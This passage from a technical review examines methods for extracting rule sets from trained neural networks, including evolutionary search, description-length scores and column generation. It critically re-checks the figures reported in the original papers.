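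Johansson and colleagues also summarise, without giving figures, their 2003 comparison with TREPAN on well-known classification problems and the advertising data. G-REX's rules were generally more accurate and easier to understand than the trees from TREPAN and See5. In *Neural networks and rule extraction for prediction and explanation*, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2003) likewise found that both the networks and the short rules from G-REX outperformed See5 on marketing data. In his later thesis, Johansson claims more broadly that G-REX's rules are significantly more accurate and compact than the trees of C5.0 and CART and the output of some well-known extraction algorithms.

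G-REX does not always find the best tree, even among close variants of the one it returns. Johansson, König and colleagues (2008), in *Increasing rule extraction accuracy by post-processing GP trees*, proposed searching an evolved tree node by node for changes that raise its accuracy, which can help only if evolution has missed some of those changes.

### Brevity

Most cases may need only a small part of a large tree. König and colleagues therefore proposed scoring trees by "brevity", the average number of tests needed to classify a case, where lower is better. In their example, 59 of 77 cases reach a leaf after one test and the other 18 after two, so the brevity is (59 + 36)/77 = 1.23. (They print 1.1234, apparently by mistake.) The measure fits the later finding by Piltaver and colleagues that people take longer to classify a case when its path through the tree is longer.

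König and colleagues tested this score on 13 small two-class data sets. They trained the trees on the true labels rather than a network's predictions, so the results concern the search and the score but not fidelity. Each run evolved 1,000 candidates over 100 generations, and they used the best of ten runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| G-REX with a penalty on length | 81.1% | 5.02 |
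| G-REX with a penalty on tests per case | 80.1% | 1.86 |
| Treefit, a greedy learner based on CART | 80.2% | not reported |

The reduction in tests was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. Some of the shortest trees ranked cases barely better than guessing. On a credit data set, the trees averaged 1.06 tests per case and were 70.7% accurate, but scored only 0.534 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where guessing scores 0.5.

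The reported penalty is also hard to reconcile with such short trees. At p = 0.05, the penalty for an extra test per case is only 0.05 percentage points. The longer trees on the credit data averaged 5.5 more tests per case, which would add a penalty of less than 0.3 points. They probably gained more than that in training accuracy, so the actual penalty may have been larger than the paper states.

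### Fuzzy rule sets

*Extraction of Fuzzy Rules from Trained Neural Network Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak, 2003) describes REX (Rule Extraction), which evolves complete sets of fuzzy rules. A fuzzy condition such as "petal length is medium" can be partly true. REX evolves the meaning of "medium" along with the rules by moving the centres of the triangular curves that give the degree of truth. A rule is as true as its least true condition, and the truest rule determines the class.

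The score counts the inputs that match the network (c), those that do not (w) and those that no rule covers (u):

score = β·c·k(w) + χ·c·k(u) + δ·k(conditions) + ε·k(fuzzy sets)

where the Greek letters are weights, k(x) = 1/x, and k(0) = 2. This formula gives the most credit for removing the last few errors. If the rules cover all 100 inputs, going from 20 errors to 19 raises c·k(w) from 4 to 4.3, while going from one error to none raises it from 99 to 200. The two size terms can never exceed δ and ε, so unless those weights are large, size mainly decides between candidates with similar fidelity.

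With populations of only 20 candidates, REX averaged 98.7% fidelity with 3.8 rules on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species. It reached 96.0% with three rules on a breast cancer data set with 30 features, but only 91.0% with four rules on a wine data set. These rule counts exclude the curves, which a reader also needs to understand the rules.

On Iris, REX found nearly the same rules as Full-RE, a decompositional method. Both separate *setosa* from the other species by petal length, Full-RE at 2.1 cm and REX at about 2.6 cm, and no flower in the data falls between the two values. Both classify long petals as *virginica*, Full-RE from 4.8 cm and REX from about 4.7 cm. This agreement makes it less likely that the rules are an artefact of either method. GEX, another genetic method, divides its population into islands, one for each class, that evolve separately.

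### From one score to a Pareto front

If a method combines fidelity and length into a single score, its user must set the length penalty before the search begins, without knowing how much fidelity each extra condition will add. For the five-input network, the choice of penalty determines which of four rule sets scores highest.

| Penalty per condition | Rule set with the highest score | Conditions | Fidelity |
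|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.56 points | The exact three-rule set | 9 | 100% |
| 1.56 to 2.08 points | Child 1 | 5 | 93.75% |
| 2.08 to 6.25 points | IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Above 6.25 points | The constant answer 0 | 0 | 75% |

None of these four is both smaller and more faithful than another, so a search for the Pareto front should keep them all. A front can also contain candidates that would not score highest under any fixed penalty. For example, a rule set with eight conditions that matched 31 of the 32 inputs would belong on this front. It would outscore child 1 only if the penalty were below 1.04 points per condition, and the exact set only if the penalty were above 3.1.

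*GA-Based Pareto Optimization for Rule Extraction from Neural Networks* (Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk, 2006) presents MulGEx, a method that searches for such a front in two stages. The first stage evolves rules for each class one at a time, as a greedy rule learner would, and stores them. The second stage starts with rule sets that each contain all the stored rules. It switches rules and conditions on or off and adjusts thresholds, with three aims: more correct answers, fewer errors, and fewer rules and conditions. Because the second stage cannot add new rules, it mostly prunes the result of the first.

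The table shows points along the fronts. Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk define fidelity as the number of correct answers minus the number of errors, and measure it on the same examples they used for extraction.

| Data set | Number of rules and resulting fidelity |
|---|---|
| Iris (150 examples) | 1: 50.0; 2: 98.2; 4: 143.0; 6: 147.6; 8: 149.5 |
| LED-24 (1,000 examples) | 3: 336.2; 6: 642.0; 9: 897.6; 12: 981.8; 15: 987.4 |
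| Monk-1 (432 examples) | 1: 108; 2: 180; 4: 324; 6: 396; 7: 432 |

Monk-1 is Dancey's robot problem, in which a robot belongs to the target class if its head and body shapes match or its jacket is red. The figures fit this definition exactly. A rule for red jackets covers 108 robots, three rules for the other class, one for each head shape, cover 72 each, and three rules for matching heads and bodies add 36 each. The second stage therefore kept the most useful rules at each size. With a default class, four rules would cover all 432 robots.

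Without a default class, the small rule sets also score lower than they could. One rule scores 50 on Iris because the other 100 flowers get no answer. A default class could classify about half of them correctly.

LED-24 consists of digits on a noisy electronic display and 17 irrelevant features. With twelve rules, MulGEx scored 981.8 when it learned from the network's labels, but only 918.4 when it learned from the original labels. The network had removed much of the noise, so its labels were easier to describe with few rules.

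Searching for a Pareto front did not clearly produce better rules than using a single weighted score. Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk compared the two only on the Iris data set, where both found rule sets with six rules and conditions in total. One set made 5.4 errors and the other 6.0. When correct answers had ten times the weight of errors and size, the front contained a smaller set (18.4 rules and conditions instead of 22.0) that made more errors (4.0 instead of 2.0). The front's practical advantage was that one run produced all the options, whereas the weighted score needed a new run for each set of weights.

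An earlier method, GenPar, evolved whole rule sets without first evolving single rules. On LED-24, its 13 rules classified 928 examples correctly, fewer than MulGEx classified with 12 rules. Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk attribute this to single rules being hard to fine-tune when the score depends on the whole set, but they call the comparison approximate because the experiments differed. Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019) also used genetic programming to search for a Pareto front, but their candidates were decision trees.

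### NeuroRule

The most recent of these methods is *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), which is unrelated to a 1990s method of the same name. It adapts EVOTER, an earlier system that evolves rule sets directly from labelled data, by replacing the true labels with the network's predictions.

Each rule joins its conditions with AND. A condition compares a feature with a constant or with another feature, and can multiply a feature by a coefficient or raise it to a power. When a condition compares a positive feature with a constant, the coefficient and power add nothing, because 2x² > 18 is the same test as x > 3. They matter when a condition compares two features, as in x1 > 2·x2. Such a test still counts as one condition, so NeuroRule's condition counts are not directly comparable with those of methods that test one feature at a time.

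Every rule also has a class and a coefficient, and each rule set has a default class. The coefficients of all rules whose conditions hold are added up for each class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. In a large rule set, a reader may therefore have to add up several coefficients to find the answer.

The basic version maximises agreement with the network, regardless of rule-set size. The second version also minimises the total number of conditions, using NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for finding Pareto fronts. NSGA-II first collects the candidates on the population's Pareto front. It sets this group aside, finds the front of the rest, and so on. Selection gives priority to earlier groups and, within a group, to candidates whose neighbours on the front are far away, which keeps the sizes varied.

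Among the first six candidates in the five-input example, child 1, C and D form the first group. A and B come next, and child 2 is last. D ranks above B because no other candidate is as small as D, even though D matches the network on only half of the inputs and B matches it on 87.5%. If the constant answer were added to the population, C and D would no longer be in the first group, because the constant answer matches at least as many inputs as either of them and has no conditions.

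#### Sizes with and without the second aim

Kodavanti and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and three medical data sets. For each data set they trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and kept the examples with extreme values as a separate test set. Each run had 100 candidates, 200 generations and a mutation probability of 0.7. The table gives the average number of conditions in the selected rule sets.

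| Data set and split | EVOTER, accuracy only | EVOTER, both aims | NeuroRule, agreement only | NeuroRule, both aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 47.5 | 3.0 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 52.8 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 150.4 | 3.3 | 64.4 | 2.5 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 61.3 | 11.0 | 132.4 | 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 72.7 | 7.8 | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 128.5 | 4.9 | 117.0 | 5.1 |
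| Diabetes, 80% | 150.6 | 10.0 | 102.9 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 181.2 | 7.5 | 101.2 | 13.9 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 177.0 | 8.0 | 196.8 | 10.1 |

Adding the second aim removed 86% to 97% of NeuroRule's conditions. Accuracy rose in 8 of 18 comparisons, fell in 9 and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 0.2 percentage points, so most of the removed conditions were bloat. NeuroRule already discards mutations that make conditions within a rule contradictory or redundant, and Kodavanti and colleagues expect its flat lists of rules to limit bloat, but neither kept the rule sets small without an explicit aim to reduce their size.

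Kodavanti and colleagues also state that NeuroRule's rule sets are consistently smaller than EVOTER's. With both aims, this is false in three of the nine cases (heart disease at 95%, and diabetes at 90% and 95%). The averages are also uncertain. They are supposed to cover ten runs, but 12 of the 36 published values have more than one decimal place, which is impossible for the mean of ten whole numbers. For example, the 38.6 for breast cancer is 38.625 in the paper, which would fit eight runs.

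The advantage of learning from the network also depends on whether the systems limit rule-set size. When neither did, NeuroRule was more accurate than EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons. When both aimed for small rule sets as well as accuracy, NeuroRule was more accurate in only 8 of 18. Three of EVOTER's diabetes accuracies are identical in the two experiments, even though its rule sets shrank by more than 90%, so some of them may be copying errors. Without these three, NeuroRule was more accurate in 7 of 15. The network's labels may help mainly by reducing overfitting in large rule sets, which limiting their size also does.

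#### Fidelity behind the accuracy figures

NeuroRule optimises fidelity, but its published results compare the rules with the true labels. With two classes, the two accuracies still put limits on fidelity. These are some of the results for the version with both aims:

| Test inputs | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% split, middle values | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
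| Heart disease, 80% split, middle values | 88.8% | 89.3% | 78.1–99.5% |
| Diabetes, 90% split, middle values | 72.6% | 71.6% | 44.2–99.0% |
| Breast cancer, 80% split, extreme values | 75.9% | 92.5% | 68.4–83.4% |
| Heart disease, 95% split, extreme values | 71.9% | 84.4% | 56.3–87.5% |

Fidelity can be determined exactly only for the first row, where the network made no errors. The version that ignored size also scored 94.7% on these inputs, so about 37 extra conditions did not raise average fidelity. It is still unclear how much the remaining 1.5 conditions explain. Malignant tumours tend to have more extreme measurements, so the middle of the data may be mostly benign, and always answering "benign" could also score well. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report the score for that constant answer.

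The diabetes result is compatible with almost any degree of agreement between the rules and the network. On extreme values, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of the nine cases. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a sign that the rules have captured general principles. The higher accuracy also means that the rules do not reproduce many of the network's mistakes on unfamiliar patients. On breast cancer, the rules and the network gave different answers for at least 16.6% of the extreme-value inputs.

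The way Kodavanti and colleagues chose candidates may also make the results for middle values too favourable. For the version with both aims, they picked the candidate with the highest accuracy on middle values in each run. They define that accuracy as a score on withheld test data, so they may have chosen the winners on the same inputs they used to evaluate them. The experiments also don't compare evolution with a greedy method, such as a decision tree trained on the network's labels, so they cannot show whether evolution was necessary.

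#### Extraction without the original data

In a final experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were no longer available. They drew random inputs within the range of each feature, labelled them with the network and evolved rules solely to agree with those labels. Accuracy on real inputs fell in 17 of 18 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Median accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the largest drop was 7.5 points, on breast cancer at the 95% split.

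Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that part of the rule set goes to reproducing its outputs there. Craven had found a similar problem with TREPAN, whose uniform queries lowered fidelity on real examples in three domains. On breast cancer at the 80% split, where the network was always right on middle values, fidelity fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. The experiment used only as many artificial inputs as there were original examples, although the network could have labelled far more, so some of the loss may come from the small sample rather than the lack of real data.

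## Description length as a penalty on size

A score that combines fidelity and size must set how many disagreements an extra condition has to remove to be worth adding. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the general form of such a score for models that imitate another model as a disagreement term plus a size term, and leaves their relative weight open. For Craven's five-input network, a penalty of 1 point per condition favours a rule set with nine conditions, and a penalty of 3 points favours one with two. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both terms in bits.

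### The two-part code

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the same n inputs, but only the sender has the network's answers. The sender transmits a rule set, followed by corrections for the inputs on which the rules and the network disagree. The total length of the message is

L(rules) + L(network's answers given the rules)

and the principle selects the rule set with the smallest total. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states the same formula for models and data in general.

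The length of the first part depends on how many conditions are possible. With 32 features, 16 thresholds for each and two directions ("above" and "below"), there are 1,024 possible conditions, so naming one takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits. A full code also includes the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, so that the receiver knows where each rule ends.

For the second part, suppose the network has two classes and the rules disagree with it on e of the n inputs. The receiver only needs to know which inputs these are, because the network's answer on them is always the other class. There are C(n, e) ways to choose e inputs from n, so identifying them takes log2 C(n, e) bits. Sending e itself takes another log2(n + 1) bits, regardless of the rule set.

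Only the message's length matters, so nobody has to send it. Other codes can be shorter overall, such as a prequential code, which predicts each answer from the earlier ones and never transmits a model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the two-part code as generally less efficient than the best alternatives. But *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, uses the two-part code because its users want the rules themselves, and the same reason applies to rule extraction.

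### Two rule sets compared

Suppose each condition takes 10 bits to encode. Rule set A has 3 conditions and gives a different output from the network on 8% of inputs, while B has 12 conditions and differs on 5%. The table leaves out the terms common to both.

| Inputs | A: conditions | A: disagreements | A: total | B: conditions | B: disagreements | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 bits | 77 bits | 107 bits | 120 bits | 54 bits | 174 bits |
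| 2,000 | 30 bits | 799 bits | 829 bits | 120 bits | 568 bits | 688 bits |

A has the shorter total description at 200 inputs and B has the shorter one at 2,000, although neither rule set has changed. B's nine extra conditions add 90 bits. At these rates, each disagreement fewer saves about 3.9 bits, so B needs about 23 fewer disagreements than A to make up the difference. It has 6 fewer at 200 inputs and 60 fewer at 2,000. The two rule sets tie near 780 inputs, where the gap of 3 percentage points between their disagreement rates amounts to about 23 disagreements.

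### The number of queries

In ordinary learning, the data set determines n. A larger data set gives stronger evidence that a small difference in error is real, so it can justify a more complicated model. In rule extraction, however, the network can label as many inputs as the analyst likes, and Craven and Shavlik rely on this in TREPAN. The analyst's choice of n then determines how much a condition must raise fidelity to justify its description length. A 10-bit condition must raise fidelity by about 1.3 percentage points with 200 inputs, 0.13 points with 2,000, and less than 0.0003 points with a million.

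With enough queries, any difference in fidelity outweighs any difference in the length of the rule list. The shortest total description would then use NN2Rules' exact list of 12,802 rules for the Adult Income network rather than the shortened list of 553.

The five-input network shows how little the extra queries need to contribute. A condition is one of ten (five features, each as is or negated), so it takes 3.3 bits to encode. The table compares the four rule sets from the discussion of Pareto fronts, first with each of the 32 possible inputs queried once and then with each queried twice. It again leaves out the bits needed to encode the numbers of rules, conditions and disagreements.

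| Rule set | Conditions | Each input once | Each input twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant answer 0 | 0 | 23.3 bits | 48.8 bits |
| IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1 | 2 | 21.8 bits | 38.7 bits |
| Child 1 | 5 | 25.6 bits | 35.9 bits |
| The exact three-rule set | 9 | 29.9 bits | 29.9 bits |

The second round of queries adds no new information, yet the selected rule set changes from the one with two conditions to the one with nine. A better code would correct each distinct input only once, but this would not help with continuous features, where nearly every query is new.

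More queries make the estimate of fidelity more precise, but they do not change how many conditions a person can read. Description length alone therefore does not determine how large a readable rule set should be.

### Setting the size

One remedy is to fix n in advance, for example at the number of real examples. The analyst can still use 100,000 queries to estimate the disagreement rates of A and B, then calculate both lengths as if there were 500 inputs. This makes the choice reproducible, but 500 is still a convention. A penalty in percentage points, such as G-REX's, also stays the same however many queries the analyst makes. G-REX usually subtracts 0.2 points per condition, which is about equal to the penalty from the 10-bit code at 1,300 inputs. B's nine extra conditions then add 1.8 points of penalty but raise fidelity by 3 points, so B always scores higher than A.

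Another option is to limit the size and choose the most faithful rule set within the limit. With a limit of ten conditions, A is chosen over B at any n. User studies give some guidance on where to set the limit, at least for rule sets that fit on a page. This method doesn't show how much fidelity a slightly larger rule set would add, which may matter if the limit is arbitrary.

Reporting the whole Pareto front avoids both problems. The front contains A and B with their sizes and fidelities, and extra queries only make the fidelity estimates more precise. It also keeps rule sets that description length would not select at any n, such as one with 8 conditions and 6.5% disagreement. A published comparison of methods should therefore report the front, but a tool that must return a single rule set still needs a cap or a fixed n.

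### GAssist

Bacardit (2004), in *Pittsburgh Genetic-Based Machine Learning in the Data Mining era*, presents GAssist, which evolves whole ordered rule sets with a score based on description length. GAssist learns from labelled data and not from a network. It minimises

W × theory length + exceptions length

where W is an adjustable weight. An exception is an example that the rules classify wrongly or not at all. With n examples, e exceptions and k classes,

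exceptions length = log2 n + e × (log2 n + log2 k)

This code lists the position and the class of every exception.

The theory length is the total cost of every feature in every rule that matches at least one training example. For a numerical feature, GAssist can divide the range into bins and join neighbouring bins into intervals, each of which the rule either accepts or rejects. With at most 25 bins and 5 intervals, a feature with i intervals costs log2 5 + i × (log2 25 + 1) bits. A feature with one interval has no effect, because that interval covers the whole range, but it still costs 8.0 bits. A condition such as "age is above 50" needs two intervals and costs 13.6 bits. Bacardit chose these formulas to favour simple rules, even where a shorter code existed.

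GAssist takes its general formula from C4.5rules, a program that turns C4.5's trees into rules. Ross Quinlan, who wrote both programs, set the weight W to 0.5 and found that its value made little difference. The value matters much more in GAssist, because the score determines which rule sets survive. In one run with W set too high, the average rule set shrank from more than 120 rules to one within a few generations, and one-rule sets could not grow again.

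GAssist therefore adjusts W during the search. At the start, it sets W so that the weighted theory length makes up about 7.5% of the score of a reference rule set. Whenever ten generations pass without a new best rule set, it multiplies W by 0.9.

Bacardit tried different starting percentages and multipliers on a breast cancer data set. The mildest settings produced an average of 4.3 rules with 95.6% accuracy on test data, and the strictest produced 2.2 rules with 95.9%. Because accuracy barely changed, it was little help in choosing a size.

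If someone used GAssist for extraction, this way of setting W would partly remove the effect of n, the number of queries. Doubling n roughly doubles the exceptions length, but the starting value of W rises in the same proportion. The balance between rule-set size and disagreement would then depend on the 7.5% setting and on how often GAssist relaxes W.

Across 25 data sets, GAssist averaged 81.4% test accuracy with 6.7 rules. A simpler method, which preferred the smaller of two rule sets whenever their training accuracies were within one percentage point, averaged 80.9% with 5.8 rules. A method that searched for a Pareto front averaged 80.6% with 9.7 rules. Bacardit warns against drawing strong conclusions from the last result, because he rebuilt that method inside GAssist, which uses different rule formats from those the method was designed for.

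The choice of default class can also affect rule-set size. In *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*, Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007) ran GAssist on Ionosphere, a data set with 351 examples. It averaged 5.7 rules and 90.0% accuracy with the more common class as the default, and 2.6 rules and 93.0% accuracy with the rarer class.

### Description-length rule lists

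*Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) uses a full two-part code without a weight. Its algorithm, Classy, also learns from data rather than from a network. Each rule in the ordered list gives a probability for every class.

Their example is a rule list for a dataset of 101 animals, with 35 yes-or-no features and seven classes. The list has four rules with one condition each, followed by a default rule. The first rule covers animals without a backbone.

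- **Rules.** Each condition takes log2 35 = 5.1 bits. With the bits that state the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, the list takes 31.12 bits.
- **Classes.** Under each rule, the code starts by treating all seven classes as equally likely and updates the probabilities after every animal. The first rule covers 10 invertebrates and 8 bugs, whose classes take 32.46 bits. All five groups together take 110.36 bits.

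The total is 141.48 bits. Without any rules, the same code would need about 255 bits for the classes. The four rules take 31 bits to encode and reduce the bits needed for the classes by about 145.

Classy builds its list greedily, adding one rule at a time just before the default rule and stopping when no further rule shortens the total description length. Proença and van Leeuwen preferred this to evolutionary search because it is faster and has fewer settings to tune. Choosing the rule that saves the most bits per example it covers, rather than the most bits overall, gave better rankings of test cases on 15 of 17 data sets and an equal or shorter total description length on 11.

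Classy tended to rank test cases better on the data sets it compressed more, with a correlation of −0.92. Proença and van Leeuwen take this as support for choosing rule lists by description length. However, the correlation is across different data sets, and some may simply be easier both to compress and to predict.

The number of examples, n, may also affect the length of the lists. When Classy could choose from rarer combinations of conditions, its lists became much longer on some data sets. These included the two largest, with 28,056 and 48,842 examples, where even a rule that covers a small share of the examples can save enough bits to be worth adding. Proença and van Leeuwen call their criterion parameter-free, which is reasonable when the data set fixes n. If Classy learned from a network's answers to queries, n would become a parameter.

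### The same rule sets under other codes

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have considerable freedom in designing a two-part code, and proves that universal codes, a broad class, give the same minimum length up to a constant. A constant hardly matters for a very large data set, but it could matter here because the conditions of A and B differ by only 90 bits. The table shows how changing one part of the original code at a time moves the point at which A and B tie. B wins above the number shown in each row.

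| Code | Inputs at the tie |
|---|---|
| Original code: 10 bits per condition, log2 C(n, e) for disagreements | 780 |
| GAssist's list of exceptions, with two classes | 320 |
| C4.5rules' weight of 0.5 on the rules | 390 |
| Conditions chosen from 35 yes-or-no features, as in Classy's example (5.1 bits) | 400 |
| GAssist's cost for one extra interval (5.6 bits) | 440 |
| Each threshold sent as a 32-bit number (38 bits per condition) | 2,960 |

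At 500 inputs, A has the shorter description under the original code, with 227 bits to B's 260, but B has the shorter one, with 369 bits to A's 429, if the sender lists the exceptions as GAssist does. A list is longer because it also conveys an order, which the receiver does not need. Each disagreement therefore adds more bits, which favours the larger rule set.

In GAssist, the order in which a feature's categories are listed can change a condition's description length, because the length depends on how many runs of accepted and rejected categories the condition contains. For a feature with ten categories, a condition that accepts the first five and the last has three runs and takes 14.3 bits. If the last category is moved next to the other five, the same condition has two runs and takes 11.0 bits. Bacardit acknowledges that the formula makes sense for ordered categories and not for unordered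 ones, but uses it for both because it favours general conditions.

Classy's code can reverse the comparison between A and B even at 2,000 inputs. With two classes, the cost of the answers under a rule that covers U inputs, e of which disagree with it, is

log2(U + 1) + log2 C(U, e)

This is the earlier code applied to each rule separately. Suppose all 160 of A's disagreements fall under one rule that covers 320 inputs. Locating them then takes about 316 bits instead of 799, because the receiver already knows that the other 1,680 inputs need no corrections. A's total is below 400 bits, while B's is above 700 if its disagreements are spread evenly over its rules. A's fidelity is still only 92%, but a reader can see that its errors all fall under one rule.

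### Two-part codes and trained networks

No published study appears to use a full two-part code to extract rules for a network's classes. The evolutionary extractors in the previous section use simpler penalties or counts. Among decompositional methods, Odense and d'Avila Garcez's comes closer because its complexity measure is a logarithm, but they set the measure's weight by hand.

The nearest work applies description length to other aspects of a model. Fischer, Olah and Vreeken (2021), in *What’s in the Box?*, use it to select rules that link neurons in different layers. Their code describes the neurons' activations, and the paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, uses terms of the same kind as log2 C(n, e). *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) also uses description length, to find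 patterns in the inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, combine a two-part code with a genetic algorithm, but they evolve small networks instead of extracting rules from them. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings with two kinds of nested brackets. The search started from a network that solved this task perfectly and ended with one that took 252 fewer bits to describe but about 9 more bits to encode the training data. Its predictions on test strings were slightly worse. If the extra 9 bits grew in proportion to the data, the perfect network would have had the shorter total description on a training set about 29 times as large.

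## Rule sets found by mathematical optimisation

When rule-set size is limited, rule extraction becomes an optimisation problem. The task is to find the rule set within the limit that disagrees with the network on the fewest inputs. Evolutionary search can find good rule sets, but it does not show how far they are from the best one. Mathematical optimisation also computes a lower bound on the number of disagreements for any rule set within the limit. A rule set that reaches this bound is provably optimal.

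### Extraction as an integer program

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, formulate the problem for labelled data with two classes. For extraction, the network's answers replace the labels. Every possible rule k for class 1 has a variable wₖ, which is 1 if the rule set includes that rule and 0 if it does not. The size cₖ of a rule is its number of conditions plus one, and the total size may not exceed a limit C:

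minimise (class 1 inputs that no chosen rule covers) + (for each class 0 input, the number of chosen rules that cover it)

subject to Σ cₖwₖ ≤ C

This loss differs slightly from the number of disagreements. A class 0 input that satisfies three rules adds 3 to the loss but is only one disagreement. The rule set with the lowest loss therefore doesn't always have the highest fidelity.

There are usually too many possible rules to give each one a variable, so column generation starts with a few and adds others only if they can lower the loss.

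### Two rounds of column generation

One example uses the 32 input combinations of Craven's five-input network, a size limit of 8, and three known rules for class 1: IF x1 AND x2, IF x1 AND x3, and IF x1 AND NOT x5. The first step relaxes the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve, by allowing a rule to be partly included, with any weight from 0 to 1.

In round 1, the best mix gives each rule a weight of 1/2. Each of the eight class 1 inputs satisfies at least two of the rules, so all are fully covered. Each rule also covers two class 0 inputs, which gives a loss of 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3. The mix uses only 4.5 of the 8 units of size.

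The solver also returns dual values, which here divide the loss of 3 among the inputs that cause it. Six class 1 inputs satisfy exactly two of x2, x3 and NOT x5, and each has a dual value of 0.5. The other two class 1 inputs satisfy all three and have a dual value of 0, because the mix covers them more than required. The size limit's dual value, λ, is also 0, because the mix is below the limit.

These values show whether a rule outside the mix could improve it. The test is the rule's reduced cost:

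(class 0 inputs it covers) − (dual values of the class 1 inputs it covers) + λ × (its size)

A rule with a negative reduced cost may lower the loss. IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 covers no class 0 inputs and four class 1 inputs, whose dual values are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so its reduced cost is −1. IF x1 has a reduced cost of 8 − 3 = 5. The lowest reduced cost is −1, and the shortest rules that reach it combine x1 with any two of x2, x3 and NOT x5. In larger problems, a second integer program searches for the rule with the lowest reduced cost, which avoids listing every rule.

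In **round 2**, with these three rules added, the best mix gives each short rule a weight of 4/15 and each long rule 7/15. The mix now uses all 8 units of size, and the loss falls to 1.6. The dual values become 0.8 for the same six inputs and 0.4 for the size limit. None of the 243 possible rules now has a negative reduced cost, so no mix of them can have a loss below 1.6.

A real rule set includes each rule entirely or not at all, so its loss is a whole number and must be at least 2. The set IF x1 AND x2; IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 has size 7 and a loss of 2. This is child 1 from the evolutionary example, and the calculation proves that no rule set within the limit has a lower loss.

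Stopping early can make the lower bound on the loss useless. Dash and colleagues calculate the bound in this case by adding C/2 times the lowest reduced cost to the current loss. After round 1 this gives 3 − 4 = −1, which adds no information because no rule set can have a loss below 0.

Dash and colleagues could solve the full problem for data sets with up to a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred true-or-false features. On one of these, tic-tac-toe, their rules were 100% accurate and had a total size of 32, the same as eight three-condition rules, one for each winning line. On larger data sets they set time limits, usually 300 seconds in all and 45 seconds for each search for a new rule, and did not prove that their rules were optimal.

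After column generation has finished, a gap can remain between the rounded bound and the best rule set, if the best mix uses fractions of rules and no set of whole rules reaches that bound. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) notes that a further search, called branch-and-price, can close this gap but would take a long time in practice. The paper's method instead picks the best subset of the rules already generated.

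### CGXplain

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) applies column generation to neural networks. Its pedagogical version, CGX-ped, runs the solver on the inputs and the network's outputs. The decompositional version, CGX-dec, starts from the resulting rules and searches each hidden layer for patterns that predict where those rules are wrong. It rewrites each pattern as conditions on the inputs, choosing the combination with the fewest errors, and keeps the new rule only if it raises fidelity. Users can set separate penalties for rules and conditions.

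The experiments covered five two-class tasks. Four also appear in the ECLAIRE experiments, and the fifth, FICO, is to predict whether homeowners repay a line of credit. Each cell gives fidelity, the number of rules and the total number of conditions, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Data set | ECLAIRE | CGX-ped | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%; 87; 263 | 92.4%; 3.6; 10.4 | 92.4%; 3.6; 10.4 |
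| MAGIC | 87.4%; 392; 1,513 | 90.4%; 5.0; 11.6 | 91.5%; 7.4; 11.6 |
| MB-ER | 94.7%; 48; 138 | 93.7%; 4.2; 17.0 | 94.7%; 5.9; 21.8 |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%; 30; 75 | 89.1%; 5.2; 27.8 | 89.6%; 6.8; 32.2 |
| FICO | 66.5%; 161; 298 | 91.1%; 3.6; 9.6 | 92.4%; 5.1; 13.4 |

CGX-dec matched or exceeded ECLAIRE's fidelity on every task with far fewer rules. Its rule sets are smaller partly because column generation produces rules for one class and leaves the other as the default, while ECLAIRE produces rules for both. But this difference in format could hardly explain a reduction from 392 rules to about 7.

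Some of the figures should be read with caution. On FICO, ECLAIRE is listed with 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy, although the network itself was only just over 70% accurate and column generation trained on the true labels reached 70.6%. ECLAIRE's fidelity and accuracy look swapped, and if they are, CGX-dec's fidelity advantage there is 7.5 points instead of 26. On MAGIC, CGX-dec is listed with 2.4 more rules than CGX-ped but the same number of conditions, which is impossible. Hemker and colleagues also write that ECLAIRE needed over 100 times as many rules on MAGIC, but in their table the factor is 53 for rules and exceeds 100 only for conditions. They also claim over 80% fewer conditions, but the reduction on MB-HIST is 57%.

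A more serious doubt is whether the methods extracted rules from the same networks. Hemker and colleagues say they ran all the baselines themselves, but ECLAIRE's fidelity on the four shared tasks matches the results published in 2021 to a tenth of a point. If they copied those results, the table compares rules for different trained networks.

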